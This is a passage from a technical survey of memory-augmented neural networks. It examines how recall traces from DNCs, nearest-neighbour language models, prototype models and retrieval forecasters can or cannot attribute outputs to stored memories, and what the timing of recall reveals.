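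This is good evidence that the reads tend to find the relevant step, but weaker evidence that the agent acted on what it read, because the LSTM could have carried the symbol to the junction in its own state. La Rosa and colleagues mention this possibility as one reason the match rate varied between runs.

### Choosing the end of a story

The second task was the Story Cloze Test, which *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) introduced. A system gets the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. The simplified DNC chose correctly in 72.1 per cent of test stories, the same share as an earlier LSTM.

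In one published example, Neil takes a ferry to Sicily, the wind blows his hair, he steps ashore, and the last sentence describes the island as breathtakingly beautiful. The network correctly chose the ending in which he enjoyed Sicily. Of the counted reads, 87 per cent went to the sentence about the ferry and only 13 per cent to the one about the island's beauty, which most people would give as the reason for choosing that ending. The ferry sentence contains the word "Sicily", which also appears in both endings. Since the network reads by similarity, it may read a sentence often only because that sentence resembles the ending.

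To test the rankings, La Rosa and colleagues gave the network only one of the four sentences, along with the endings, and checked whether it still chose the same ending. The table shows how often it did with $N_c = 10$.

| Sentence given alone | Training stories | Development stories | Test stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most read | 66.0% | 73.3% | 63.8% |
| Random | 57.5% | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| Least read | 51.3% | 53.3% | 53.6% |

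When the network had only the most-read sentence, it switched to the other ending in 36.2 per cent of the test stories. La Rosa and colleagues' conclusion that the most-read sentences are sufficient to reproduce the choice is therefore too strong. They call these sentences prime implicants, a term from logic for a minimal set of conditions that guarantees a result whatever else is true.

With two endings, random guessing would reproduce half of the choices. If a sentence determines the choice in a share $p$ of stories and the network in effect guesses in the rest, the rate of reproduction is $p + (1-p)/2$. The top sentence's rate of 63.8 per cent gives a $p$ of about 28 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for a random sentence and 7 per cent for the least-read one. The ranking is clearly better than a random pick, but on this estimate the top sentence was enough in fewer than a third of the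 stories.

Two further tests checked whether the ranking depends on what the network has learned. In an untrained network, the most-read sentence reproduced 56.0 per cent of the choices and the least-read 55.4 per cent, so the ranking was almost useless, as expected. In a network that La Rosa and colleagues trained on stories with shuffled labels, the least-read sentence did better, reproducing 62.8 per cent of the choices against 51.8 per cent for the most-read. They suggest that this network had learned to choose the ending that was *less* similar to what it recalled. If so, the most-read sentence isn't always the one that best accounts for the choice, because that depends on how the rest of the network uses the recalled material.

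A useful control would have been to give the network the two endings without the story. Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test*, trained a model on the endings alone, and it chose correctly 72.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the simplified DNC did with the whole story. The people who wrote the wrong endings had apparently left clues in their style. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) similarly reported that a model without BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 75.9 per cent with only the endings and 77.8 per cent with the whole story. A stronger model with BERT lost more without the story, falling from 90.1 to 80.6 per cent.

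This doesn't show that the DNC ignored the stories, because if it had, any single sentence would have reproduced its choice every time. But the network had trained only on four-sentence stories, so a one-sentence story may have disrupted it regardless of the sentence's content. A run without any story would help separate the effect of the content from the effect of the unusual input, but La Rosa and colleagues don't report one.

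The clues in the endings also affect a comparison with LIME, a general-purpose method that perturbs the input, for example by removing words, and fits a simple model to how the prediction changes. LIME took about 15 minutes per story, while the explanation module took a few seconds. LIME also gave almost all the weight to words in the endings, which La Rosa and colleagues treat as a drawback because they wanted to know which part of the story mattered. But the endings may have driven many of the choices, and a ranking of only the four story sentences could not show this.

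In the 2021 paper, La Rosa and colleagues also rewrote parts of a story about two people who meet online and fall in love. Before the changes, the network gave the correct ending a probability of 89.0 per cent.

| Rewritten sentence | Share of counted reads | Probability of the correct ending |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 39% | 60.7% |
| Third | 36% | 77.7% |
| Third and fourth | 75% | 37.0% |
| Second | 21% | 89.0% |

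The two most-read sentences mattered most, and the network switched endings only when both changed. However, the second sentence received a fifth of the reads and rewriting it changed nothing, so a sentence's share of reads does not measure its influence. The evidence also comes from a single story, with replacement sentences that the authors wrote themselves.

### How many reads to log

The results depend on $N_c$, the number of slots logged for each read. La Rosa and colleagues tried several values on the development stories.

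| Slots logged | Most-read sentence | Least-read sentence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 75.6% | 60.0% | 15.6 |
| Top 5 | 75.6% | 60.0% | 15.6 |
| Top 10 | 73.3% | 53.3% | 20.0 |
| Top 25 | 71.1% | 40.0% | 31.1 |
| All above the median | 40.0% | 48.9% | −8.9 |

A short log contains only the slots with the most weight, so it is good for finding the top sentence. But it often contains no reads for two or three of the sentences, which makes the choice of the least-read one almost random. A longer log covers more of the story and identifies the least useful sentence better, but it also counts many weak reads. When the log included every slot above the median, the most-read sentence did worse than the least-read one.

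The smaller differences in the table may be noise. All ten percentages are whole multiples of 1/45, so they could come from as few as 45 stories, although the paper describes them as averages over ten runs. With only 45 stories, the fall from 75.6 to 71.1 per cent would be a difference of two stories.

Changing $N_c$ does not affect the DNC's predictions, because it is only a setting in the log, whereas changing $k$ in the time-series forecaster that recalls its top $k$ matches changes the forecast. Two engineers who choose different values of $N_c$ could therefore publish different explanations of the same computation. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge this and say there is no general rule for choosing $N_c$. They recommend setting it from knowledge of the task, as they did in the maze, or tuning it on development data.

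### When the network bypasses its memory

A DNC can read from its memory at every step and still answer from the controller alone. Franke and colleagues observed this when they trained DNCs from different random starting weights on bAbI, a set of 20 simple question-answering tasks. Runs that performed well used the memory heavily. In the runs that failed to converge, the memory had almost no influence on the correct answer. Franke and colleagues suspect that the direct connection from controller to output lets the network succeed quickly early in training, when the memory still returns noise, and that it then never learns to use the memory.

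Their remedy is bypass dropout, which switches off random parts of this direct connection during training. In a DNC without temporal links, it reduced the average error rate from 17.6 to 9.7 per cent. La Rosa and colleagues adopted it with a dropout rate of 0.2. They also checked the trained network by setting the controller's direct output to zero, and the network's accuracy on the story test fell only from 72.1 to 68.8 per cent.

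That check concerns the average over all stories. The 2021 paper says that the network might still ignore its memory for some predictions, that it is hard to tell when this happens, and that the problem remains open. The recall trace doesn't reveal these cases, because the read heads produce recall weights whether or not the output layer uses the result. In the thesis, La Rosa suggests detecting them with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each recalled vector.

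### Tracing a passkey through 262,144 slots

Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, describe a design with a much larger memory, which they added to small 12-layer language models. Each memory layer has 262,144 slots, and each token (a word or part of a word) reads only eight. The rest have a recall weight of exactly zero, so the log can list every read without a cut-off.

Comparing each query with 262,144 keys would be slow, so the layer splits the query into two halves and compares each half with its own list of 512 half-keys. Every slot corresponds to one pair of half-keys (512 × 512 = 262,144). The layer takes the eight best half-keys from each list, adds up the scores for the 64 possible pairs, and reads the slots for the eight best pairs. This takes only 1,024 comparisons and still finds the eight best pairs overall, because a pair can't be among them unless each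 half is among the eight best on its list.

The values in the slots are "fast weights", which means that they keep changing while the model is in use. The layer reads a chunk of text and then adjusts each slot that it read so that similar queries will recall what came next:

$$V_i \leftarrow V_i + \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{t} g_t\, s_{t,i}\,\big(v_{t+1} - \hat{v}_t\big)$$

$V_i$ is the value in slot $i$, and $N_i$ is the number of times the layer read that slot in the chunk. The recall weight is $s_{t,i}$, the recalled vector is $\hat{v}_t$, and $v_{t+1}$ is the vector for the next token. The gate $g_t$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the layer relies on its memory at that token. One write moves the recalled vector only an eighth of the way to its target if the eight slots have equal recall weights, the gate is 1, and no other token uses those slots. This may help explain why rereading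 a text improved the results so much.

Zhao and Jones tested recall by hiding five needles, each with a four-character code and a six-digit value, in a text of about 4,000 tokens and asking for one of the values. After one reading, some of the models answered correctly less than 10 per cent of the time. A second reading raised this above 50 per cent in many cases, and further readings raised it above 70 per cent.

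They then traced one answer, 964876, from a model that had processed the text four times. The model had two of these memory layers, so it read 16 slots for each digit. For each slot, the log shows the token whose query addressed it in the latest write, the next token (which the slot was meant to return), and the surrounding text. An engineer can therefore read the entry directly, which was impossible with the bare hidden state.

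For the first digit, 7 of the 16 slots pointed to the right place in the text, compared with 10 to 13 for each of the other digits. The first digit is probably harder because the same wording introduces every value, whereas a query for a later digit can also use the digits before it. Of the nine wrong slots for the first digit, four pointed to other six-digit values and five to unrelated passages. Zhao and Jones conclude that agreement across many slots makes up for errors in individual ones. That is plausible, but the published trace doesn't show the recall weights, so we can't tell how much weight the correct slots had.

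Some of the wrong slots contain codes that are not among the five in this text, such as 4ad4 and 7ff8. These codes were presumably left over from an earlier test text. A trace with clear provenance can reveal old material still in the memory even when the final answer is correct, as it was here.

The labels in the log are inexact. A write usually moves a slot's content only part of the way towards the new value, so older content can remain under the latest label. Several tokens may also write to the same slot. In windows of about 32,000 tokens, Zhao and Jones found that 56 to 85 per cent of slot accesses, depending on the dataset, went to slots used more than once in the same window. La Rosa and colleagues avoided sharing by giving each step an empty slot, but this would be hard to do for very long texts with a fixed number of slots.

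These models can also learn to ignore their memory. When Zhao and Jones added the layer to models with full softmax attention, which can already look back at every token, the gates settled near zero. They got the models to use the memory more by restricting attention to the latest 512 tokens during most of the training, much as bypass dropout weakens the DNC's direct connection. The gate does make the problem easier to spot, because it provides a number for each token and layer that can go into the trace:

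$$o_t = g_t\,\hat{v}_t + (1-g_t)\,v_t$$

The layer's output $o_t$ mixes the recalled vector with $v_t$, which comes from the current token. When the gate is near zero, the listed slots contribute almost nothing to $o_t$. When the gate is high, recalled material enters the next part of the network, but later layers can still discard it. Zhao and Jones don't report removing the matching slots to test whether the model would still produce 964876.

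## When does an output split exactly into contributions from memories?

The networks in the previous section process what they recall through further layers, so we can't tell from a log of their reads how much of the output each memory supplied. Some designs only do addition after reading, as CLA does to make its forecast. The nearest-neighbour language model, introduced in *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019), does something similar with words. The probability it gives to any next word is exactly the sum of one term for each recalled memory and one for the base learner.

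### A store of contexts and next words

A language model computes a probability for every word that could come next in a text. Khandelwal and colleagues took a trained transformer as the base learner, ran it once over a collection of text without further training, and stored one memory for each word. Each memory's key is a vector of 1,024 numbers that the network computes from the preceding words, and its value is the word that came next. Their store for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, holds 103 million memories.

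To make a prediction, the system runs the current text through the same network, uses the resulting vector as the query, and finds the 1,024 memories with the nearest keys. It turns their squared distances $d_i$ into recall weights with a softmax:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(-d_i)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}}\exp(-d_j)}$$

$\mathcal{N}$ is the set of recalled memories. Each one votes for its own word $v_i$ with weight $a_i$, and adding up the votes for a word $y$ gives its nearest-neighbour probability, $p_{kNN}(y)$. A word that no recalled memory holds gets zero, which would often be disastrous, so the system mixes the votes with the base learner's own probability:

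$$p(y) = \lambda\,p_{kNN}(y) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{LM}(y)$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The best value on WikiText-103 was 0.25, but 0.65 worked best when the store covered a kind of text the base learner had not trained on.

### Splitting a word's probability

Writing out the votes gives the split:

$$p(y) = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{N},\;v_i=y}\lambda a_i \;+\; (1-\lambda)\,p_{LM}(y)$$

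A memory that holds the word $y$ contributes $\lambda a_i$, and a memory that holds another word contributes nothing.

Suppose a text breaks off before the name of a French city. The system retrieves three memories at distances 1, 2 and 3, whose next words are Paris, Paris and Lyon. The base learner gives Paris a probability of 0.20, and $\lambda$ is 0.25.

| Source | Next word | Distance | Recall weight | Contribution to "Paris" |
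|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory 1 | Paris | 1 | 0.665 | 0.166 |
| Memory 2 | Paris | 2 | 0.245 | 0.061 |
| Memory 3 | Lyon | 3 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Base learner | | | | 0.150 |
| Total | | | 1.000 | 0.377 |

The memories supply 0.227 of the 0.377, or 60 per cent, but they raise the probability by only 0.177. The base learner alone would have given Paris 0.20, and mixing reduces this to 0.15 before the memories' share is added. In general, the change is $\lambda(p_{kNN}-p_{LM})$, which can be negative. For example, if the base learner gives "Nice" a probability of 0.10 and no recalled memory holds that word, the mixture lowers it to 0.075. Each memory's contribution to "Nice" is then zero, even though mixing in the memories caused the fall.

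The split also applies to only one word at a time. The probability of a ten-word sentence is a product of ten such sums, and multiplying them out produces terms that combine memories recalled at different words. If the system always outputs the most probable word, the same problem arises as with CLA's trades, because a contribution either changes which word is chosen or doesn't.

Khandelwal and colleagues publish several real traces. In one, the text describes a New Zealand rugby team of the 1880s that had "made a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". A single memory, from another passage about the same team, has a recall weight of 0.998. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, it contributes 0.25 of the total probability of 0.34. In another trace, the next word is the title of Bizet's opera *Carmen*. The published list shows three memories. Two of them hold the right word, but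 they supply only about two-thirds of the recall weight for it, and the rest comes from memories that the list omits.

The base learner's term also depends on the stored text. In the WikiText-103 test, the store held the same articles that had trained the network, so a sentence could affect a prediction both as a memory and through the network's parameters. The split counts only the sentence's effect as a memory.

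In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a base learner on public-domain and permissively licensed text and kept copyrighted or sensitive text for the store. They argue that this makes it possible to credit the owners of the stored text and to remove their material on request. Given the text so far, a stored book can affect the next word only through the recalled memories. The accuracy of the credit then depends on whether a contribution is a good measure of what the book was worth.

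### Where the split is lost

An output splits exactly into contributions from memories only if every step from the recalled values to the output is an addition or a multiplication by a fixed number. Most neural networks also contain nonlinear steps. For example, suppose a unit receives the sum $u$ of two recalled values and outputs $\max(0, u-3)$. If memories A and B each return 2, then $u$ is 4 and the output is 1. Either memory alone would produce 0, so the separate outputs don't add up to the combined output.

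Different rules credit A with different shares of that 1. A gets nothing if we count only what it produces alone, and all of it if we count how much the output falls when A is deleted. The same is true of B. The Shapley value gives each memory half. We could also write the output as 2 + 2 − 3, which adds up but credits each memory with twice the whole output. This sum also holds only when the unit is on, which requires both memories. The choice of rule matters even more in a large network, which has many thousands of such units in successive layers.

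Min and colleagues also tested a system that places retrieved passages in the base learner's input. The retrieved text then passes through every layer, so the output no longer splits exactly into contributions from each passage. Agents that read written notes work much the same way. In forecasting, *TimeRAF* (2024) merges retrieved series with the current one and runs the result through a large pretrained forecaster. *TS-RAG* (2025) similarly encodes the retrieved continuations and mixes them with the model's internal representation of the current window.

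Other forecasters keep the later steps linear, so each memory's contribution to the output can be separated exactly. *Channel-wise Retrieval for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes one that passes each recalled continuation through a linear map, averages the results, and adds a fixed multiple of the average to an ordinary forecast. The forecaster in *Stationarity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (2026) averages a direct forecast with a weighted sum of recalled continuations, then applies a final linear map.

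The forecast of Han and colleagues can also be split exactly. The layers after recall are linear, so an engineer can send each weighted stretch through them separately. The results, plus the part from the current window and any constant, add up to the forecast.

Gates are an intermediate case. In *Semantics-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (2026), the forecaster mixes a direct forecast with a recalled one and computes the mixing weight from both. The mixture splits exactly if we hold that weight at its actual value, but a different memory would also have changed the weight. *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (2024) similarly modifies the nearest-neighbour language model by setting $\lambda$ at each step according to how uncertain the retrieval is. A useful log of either system has to include the mixing weight at every step.

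### Exact sums that explain little

Language models usually end with a nonlinear step, the softmax that turns a score for each word (its logit) into a probability. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, built a model called PRISM that splits the scores. It approximates the network's final hidden state with a small set of learned vectors, or prototypes, and keeps the remainder as a residual $r_t$. The scores are then

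$$\ell_t = W r_t + \sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}_t} a_{t,i}\,W p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is a prototype, $a_{t,i}$ is its weight, $\mathcal{K}_t$ is the set of active prototypes, and the matrix $W$ converts vectors into word scores. After the softmax, the output no longer splits exactly, because a prototype's effect on a word's probability depends on the scores it is added to. For example, suppose there are only two candidate words and a prototype adds 2 to the score of one of them. That word's probability rises from 50 to 88 per cent if the scores were level, but from 88 to 98 per cent if the word was already 2 ahead.

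The scores split exactly with any prototypes, even random ones, because the residual is defined as whatever the prototypes fail to capture. The usefulness of the split therefore depends on how much the residual contributes and whether the prototypes are meaningful. On a collection of simple children's stories, the model's prediction error (cross-entropy) was 1.25. Removing the residual increased it by 0.64 and removing the prototypes increased it by 8.08, so the predictions depended much more on the prototypes than on the residual.

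Ley and colleagues also trained a version without the part of training that pulls prototypes towards real examples. Its error was almost the same, at 1.24, but its splits were much harder to read. For a sentence about a birthday cake, the prototype with the largest contribution favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child", whereas in the standard version it favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter". In both versions, the contributions add up exactly to the output. Even a meaningful prototype doesn't trace back to a single past example.

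### Crediting memories for a gain with another cause

The nearest-neighbour language model reduced perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.65 to 16.12, a record at the time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 16 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words.

The result was puzzling because the base learner had already trained on everything in the store. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that explicit memories help with rare patterns, such as names and facts, which are hard to encode in a network's parameters. The traces they published fit that explanation, but the researchers had picked cases where the store helped a lot.

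*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) examined where the benefit of the store comes from across a whole test set, using a larger base learner, GPT-2 XL. The store again improved predictions on average, but the gains came from common words, contrary to what a few striking traces had suggested. For words that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the recalled memories gave the correct word a lower probability than the base learner did. For most rare words, the recalled memories didn't include the correct word at all.

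In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) tested whether the gain comes from the memories. They trained their own base learner on WikiText-103 and gave it a store of nearly 150 million memories, which took up about 300 gigabytes. They then replaced the store with a small trained table containing one vector for each of the 33,000 words and word parts in the vocabulary. The table contains no past examples, but it receives the same query as the store did and produces its own probabilities, which the system mixes with the base learner's as before.

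| System | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Base learner alone | 21.75 |
| With the full store | 19.10 |
| With the trained table and no store | 20.35 |
| With a second network and no store | 18.94 |

Xu, Alon and Neubig report that the table recovered about 55 per cent of the gain. The perplexities above give 53 per cent.

Such a table can help because it gives a second prediction from a slightly different representation of the same text. The query comes from the network's last layer, just before its final processing step, whereas the base learner predicts from the result of that step. The table alone has a perplexity of 22.58, worse than the base learner's, but the average of two imperfect predictors is often better than either.

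This is a serious problem for anyone who treats exact contributions as credit. The arithmetic in the Paris example correctly assigns 0.227 to two memories, but on average a component with no memories could provide more than half of the improvement. A company that paid the owners of stored text in proportion to their contributions would partly be paying them for the benefit of using the network's last layer twice.

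The memories still matter despite this finding. Giving the table up to nine vectors per word didn't consistently improve results, but enlarging the store kept helping up to its full size. Mixing the base learner with just a second network, trained from a different random start, worked better than mixing it with just the store, but three networks plus the store did better than four networks.

The store looks best in a hypothetical system that always uses whichever of its two components predicts the next word better. This system would reach a perplexity of 14.08 with the store, 14.98 with the second network and 16.95 with the table. So the store seems to be much better than the table on particular words, although the second network comes fairly close to the store.

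We also can't discount every contribution by 55 per cent, because that figure is an average over a whole test set. In the rugby example, the memory's content may have mattered a great deal. We could investigate this by running the version with the table alongside the version with the store and comparing them word by word.

The result also comes from a store that only repeated the training text. When Khandelwal and colleagues trained a network on 100 million tokens and gave it a store of about 3 billion, perplexity fell from 19.59 to 13.73, lower than the 15.17 of a network trained on all 3 billion. Most of that store was new to the base learner, as were the copyrighted books in the system of Min and colleagues. A second look at the last layer can't supply facts that were missing from the training text. Base learners have also improved, and the benefit of a store tends to shrink as they do.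 In tests by Xu, Alon and Neubig on WikiText-103, a store reduced perplexity by 3.41 for a network with 82 million parameters but by only 0.80 for one with 774 million.

Searching 150 million keys exactly is slow, so these systems use an approximate search that can miss some of the nearest memories and misjudge distances. Xu, Alon and Neubig found that exact search raised perplexity from 19.17 to 19.74, although they had expected it to do better. They suspect that the approximation errors stop the system from relying too heavily on its training text. Adjusting the softmax temperature removed some of the difference, but the approximate choice of neighbours still did slightly better. An auditor therefore needs the neighbours and distances that the system used, because recomputing them exactly would split a different prediction from the one the system made.

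### A forecaster built to add up

*PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) presents a forecaster designed so that the contributions of its input patches add up to the forecast. A patch might be one day of hourly electricity prices. The patches come from the current input, not from a store, but the same order of operations could work for recalled memories.

The forecaster first encodes each patch separately. This step can be as nonlinear as necessary because the patches don't interact yet. The forecaster then mixes them once with softmax attention. Everything after that is linear, so the output is a sum of terms, one for each patch.

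The attention weights and the scale that the forecaster uses to convert its output back into prices still depend on all the patches. Changing one patch can therefore change the contributions of the others. The method also can't show the contributions of fixed information, such as a product's category, because the encoder blends it into every patch.

The constraint did not reduce accuracy much overall. Among ten forecasters tested on seven standard datasets, PatchDecomp was statistically in the top group by squared error and in the second group by absolute error. On one of the seven, a set of electricity-transformer readings, its errors were much larger than those of a simple linear model.

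Tomioka and Yoshimura also tested whether the contributions reflected how much the forecast depended on each patch. In five electricity markets, they substituted average values for the 5 to 15 per cent of patches with the largest contributions. This changed the forecast more than replacing random patches did. The change was also larger than in the same test on the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecaster whose attention weights often serve as explanations. The comparison with random patches is the better evidence, because two forecasters may differ in how sensitive they are to missing data.

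### Absorbing the store into a network

Exact splits by memory require the system to keep its store, which is expensive. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, use the store only during training. They built one from 207 billion tokens of text, computed its nearest-neighbour probabilities, and trained a second network to reproduce them. The training loss at each position is

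$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,D_{KL}\big(p_{kNN}\,\|\,p_{mem}\big) + (1-\beta)\big[-\log p_{mem}(x_t)\big]$$

The first term measures how far the new network's probabilities $p_{mem}$ are from those of the store, and the second is the usual penalty for giving the actual next word $x_t$ a low probability. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between them. In use, the system mixes the new network with a base learner in the familiar way:

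$$p(y) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{LM}(y) + \alpha\,p_{mem}(y)$$

This split is still exact, but it has only two terms. The second comes from a network with up to 6.9 billion parameters and no separate entries, so it can't be divided among memories.

Wei and colleagues raised the average score of a 410-million-parameter base learner on 17 benchmarks from 29.86 to 37.34 by attaching the largest memory network. A single 12-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 37.24.

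The memory network also imitates its store fairly closely. On 1,024 samples from a store of biology texts, the network's most probable word matched the store's 86.6 per cent of the time. Making their probabilities identical would have required moving an average of 8 per cent of the probability between words. The samples came from the network's training text, so agreement on new text may be lower.

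The network didn't read the memories in the store. An engineer who still had the store could look up the nearest memories for any prediction and present them as its sources, but those are the memories the original system would have read. In more than one in eight samples, the network's top word differed from the original system's.

Wei and colleagues ran a control much like the trained table. They replaced the memory network with a network of the same size trained on the same specialist text in the ordinary way, without the store's probabilities. It produced about 43 per cent of the memory network's gain on a biology benchmark and 57 per cent on a legal one, with base learners of two different sizes. Unlike the table, this control had specialist knowledge, but much of the benefit again came from adding a second predictor. The rest came from imitating recalled memories.

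They write that the memory network has "stronger traceability to its training data", but they mean something different from a recall trace. They gave it the beginning of a training example and checked whether it reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly. It did so 49.7 per cent of the time, against 42.4 per cent for the ordinary network. Exact reproduction shows that the network retained the text, but it doesn't show which stored texts influenced a particular prediction.

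## What can the times of recall tell us?

A contribution describes a memory's part in one prediction. To follow a memory across many predictions, we can arrange the recall trace as a timeline of when the system wrote and read that memory. Philps and colleagues use this kind of evidence to link a memory from January 2007 to the financial crisis.

### Lag and recurrence

A recall timeline shows when each memory was written and when it was recalled. We can use these times to calculate the memory's lag and recurrence. Lag is the time between writing a memory and recalling it. Recurrence is the number of separate periods in which the system recalls it. A memory written in January 2007 and first recalled in September 2008 has a lag of 20 months. If the system stops recalling it and then starts again in 2013, its recurrence is two.

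The timeline also depends on what counts as a recall. CLA's charts show only the model with the highest weight. Counting every model with more than 20 per cent of the weight would produce a different timeline from the same run.

Older memories have also had more time to recur. By 2017, a memory from 2007 had had ten years to do so, and one from 2015 only two. A lag cannot be longer than the memory's lifetime, which Nguyen and colleagues define as the time between its writing and its removal.

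A timeline might show the return of an old regime, a period in which the data followed a particular pattern. It might also reveal a stale memory, which the system keeps recalling after the conditions behind it have permanently ended. A third possibility is a misplaced match, where past and present look alike but lead to different outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical electricity demand curves, one from a normal summer day and the other from a heatwave that the data don't yet show.

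All three can produce the same timeline, in which an old memory comes back into use. We need other evidence to tell them apart, such as how accurate the memory's forecasts were each time it was recalled, or an independent measure of the conditions.

### A network that learns when to recall

In *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories*, Lu, Hasson and colleagues (2022) studied recall timing in an artificial task where they controlled what the network needed to know. They wanted to explain an experiment in which people watched a television episode either straight through or with a day's break between the halves. Brain scans suggested that people who had the break recalled more at the start of the second half.

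In the task, an event has 16 steps. At each step, the network observes one feature of the situation, such as the weather, and predicts which of four states, such as a barista's mood, comes next. One feature determines each state, but the features appear in random order, so the network may have to predict the barista's mood before it has observed the weather. In that case, only a memory of an earlier event in the same situation can help.

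The network is an LSTM with a store of snapshots of its own cell state. A gate controls recall:

$$e_{t,i} = g_t \cdot \mathrm{sim}(h_t, m_i)$$

Here $e_{t,i}$ is the input that memory $m_i$ receives at step $t$, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures its similarity to the network's current state $h_t$, and $g_t$ is the gate. The memories then compete by suppressing one another, and the network adds the weighted result to its cell state. Training rewards correct predictions, penalises wrong ones, and gives "don't know" a score of zero.

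Lu and colleagues compared three conditions, each with three events:

| Condition | Earlier event with the same situation? | Cell state before the last event |
|---|---|---|
| Recent memory | Yes | Kept |
| Distant memory | Yes | Wiped |
| No memory | No | Nothing relevant |

The store held the same memories in the recent and distant conditions, but the network activated them much more strongly in the distant condition, where its cell state was missing information. Even there, the gate was lower at steps where the network had already observed the feature it needed. Recall is worth the risk mainly when the network is uncertain, because the store also holds a "lure" from an unrelated event, which could overwrite correct information.

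The gate also opened in the no-memory condition, although the store held nothing useful. An open gate therefore indicates that the network lacks information, not that it has found a relevant memory. A useful log would record the gate and the memories' activation separately over time.

Recall times also depended on the penalty for wrong predictions. When the penalty was higher, the network waited longer before recalling, so that it could observe more features and avoid the lure. In the distant condition, it answered "don't know" 15.8 per cent of the time with a penalty of 4 and 0.3 per cent with no penalty. The time of a recall therefore reflects how cautious the system is as well as when the memory became relevant.

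### Why the end of an event is a good time to store

Lu and colleagues chose when the network would store memories, rather than training it to learn this. They compared storing one snapshot at the end of each event with also storing one midway through, and found that the extra snapshots made predictions worse.

A midway snapshot contains fewer features because the network has observed only half of the event. This makes snapshots from different events harder to tell apart, so lures become more active. Even so, the network tended to recall the right event's midway snapshot more strongly than its fuller end snapshot. The network's cell state strongly encodes how far through an event it is, and early in a new event, that position is closer to the midway point than to the end. Lu and colleagues also trained a version with midway snapshots from the start of training, but storing only at the end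 still worked better.

This is a misplaced match with a known cause. The network recalls a memory from the correct event, but it does so partly because of the memory's position in the sequence, and it gets less information than it could have. On a timeline, the recall would look successful. A seasonal forecaster could have a similar problem if it recalled last March mainly because the current month is March.

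The results are averages over 15 trained networks in a simple world where the researchers marked the boundaries between events. Still, they give some support to CLA's practice of saving a model when a regime seems to end, since by then the model has had the most time to learn from that regime. But CLA mixes in its memories at every step, with no gate that responds to uncertainty, so we can't infer from the timing of a recall that the base learner needed help.

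### First the episode, then the moment

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards mental time travel*, built a memory whose trace has two levels of time. They designed it for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The agent divides its past into chunks of fixed length, such as 32 steps, and averages each chunk to make a summary. When it recalls, it compares the present with all the summaries, picks the best $k$ chunks, and only then looks at individual steps inside them:

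$$R = \mathrm{softmax}(q \cdot S), \qquad r = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} R_i \, A(x, C_i)$$

$S$ contains the summaries, $q$ is the query, and $R_i$ is the weight of chunk $C_i$. The function $A$ applies ordinary attention within a chunk, using the current input $x$. If a chunk has a weight of 0.6 and a step in it has an attention weight of 0.5, that step's overall recall weight is 0.3. With 100 chunks of 32 steps and $k$ set to 8, the agent makes 356 comparisons instead of 3,200.

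The design helped in tasks where a single remembered step isn't enough. In one, the agent watched eight dancers perform in turn and then had to go to the one who had done a particular dance. With long delays between the dances, it chose correctly 97.2 per cent of the time. An agent with a more conventional transformer memory was correct 49.2 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 12.5 per cent.

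The first stage narrows the search to a period and the second to a moment, but both are less exact than they look. A fixed-length chunk can contain the end of one event and the start of another. If averaging hides the one step that matters, the agent never searches that chunk, and the trace does not record the failure. The agent also has four memory layers with separate recall weights. From the second layer up, the stored vectors already include material recalled by the layer below, so some of what a memory contains may come from a different time than its date.

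An appendix to *Towards mental time travel* checks the timing of recall in a task where the relevant memory is known. The agent learned names for new objects in four successive episodes, with a test after each. The final test unexpectedly asked for a word from the first episode, and the agent chose correctly in 93 of 100 runs. In those 93 runs, all four layers gave the memory of the first learning phase more weight in the final test, when it was relevant, than in the third test, when it was not.

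This comparison is well designed. It uses the same memory in the same run, and the memory was older when its weight was higher, so a preference for recent material can't explain the result. But it leaves out the seven runs where the agent failed, in which a mistimed recall would be most interesting. In most of these supplementary analyses, a configuration error also gave the agent a longer short-term window than intended, which could have affected how it used the store.

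### Reading market history into a timeline

No one knows which past month a stock-picking system should recall. Philps and colleagues instead identified when CLA's memories had the highest weight and named events from those periods.

| Chart | Memory | Period of highest weight | Events named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | July 2006 | September 2007 – October 2008 | The "Quant Quake" and the collapse of Lehman Brothers |
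| 2018 | December 2009 | 2011 – mid-2014 | Euro-zone crisis and recovery |
| 2018 | December 2009 | Late 2016 | None |
| 2019 | January 2007 | September 2008 – December 2010 | Financial crisis and government stimulus |
| 2019 | January 2007 | 2013 | Stimulus in Europe |
| 2019 | January 2007 | 2015–16 | Stimulus in China |

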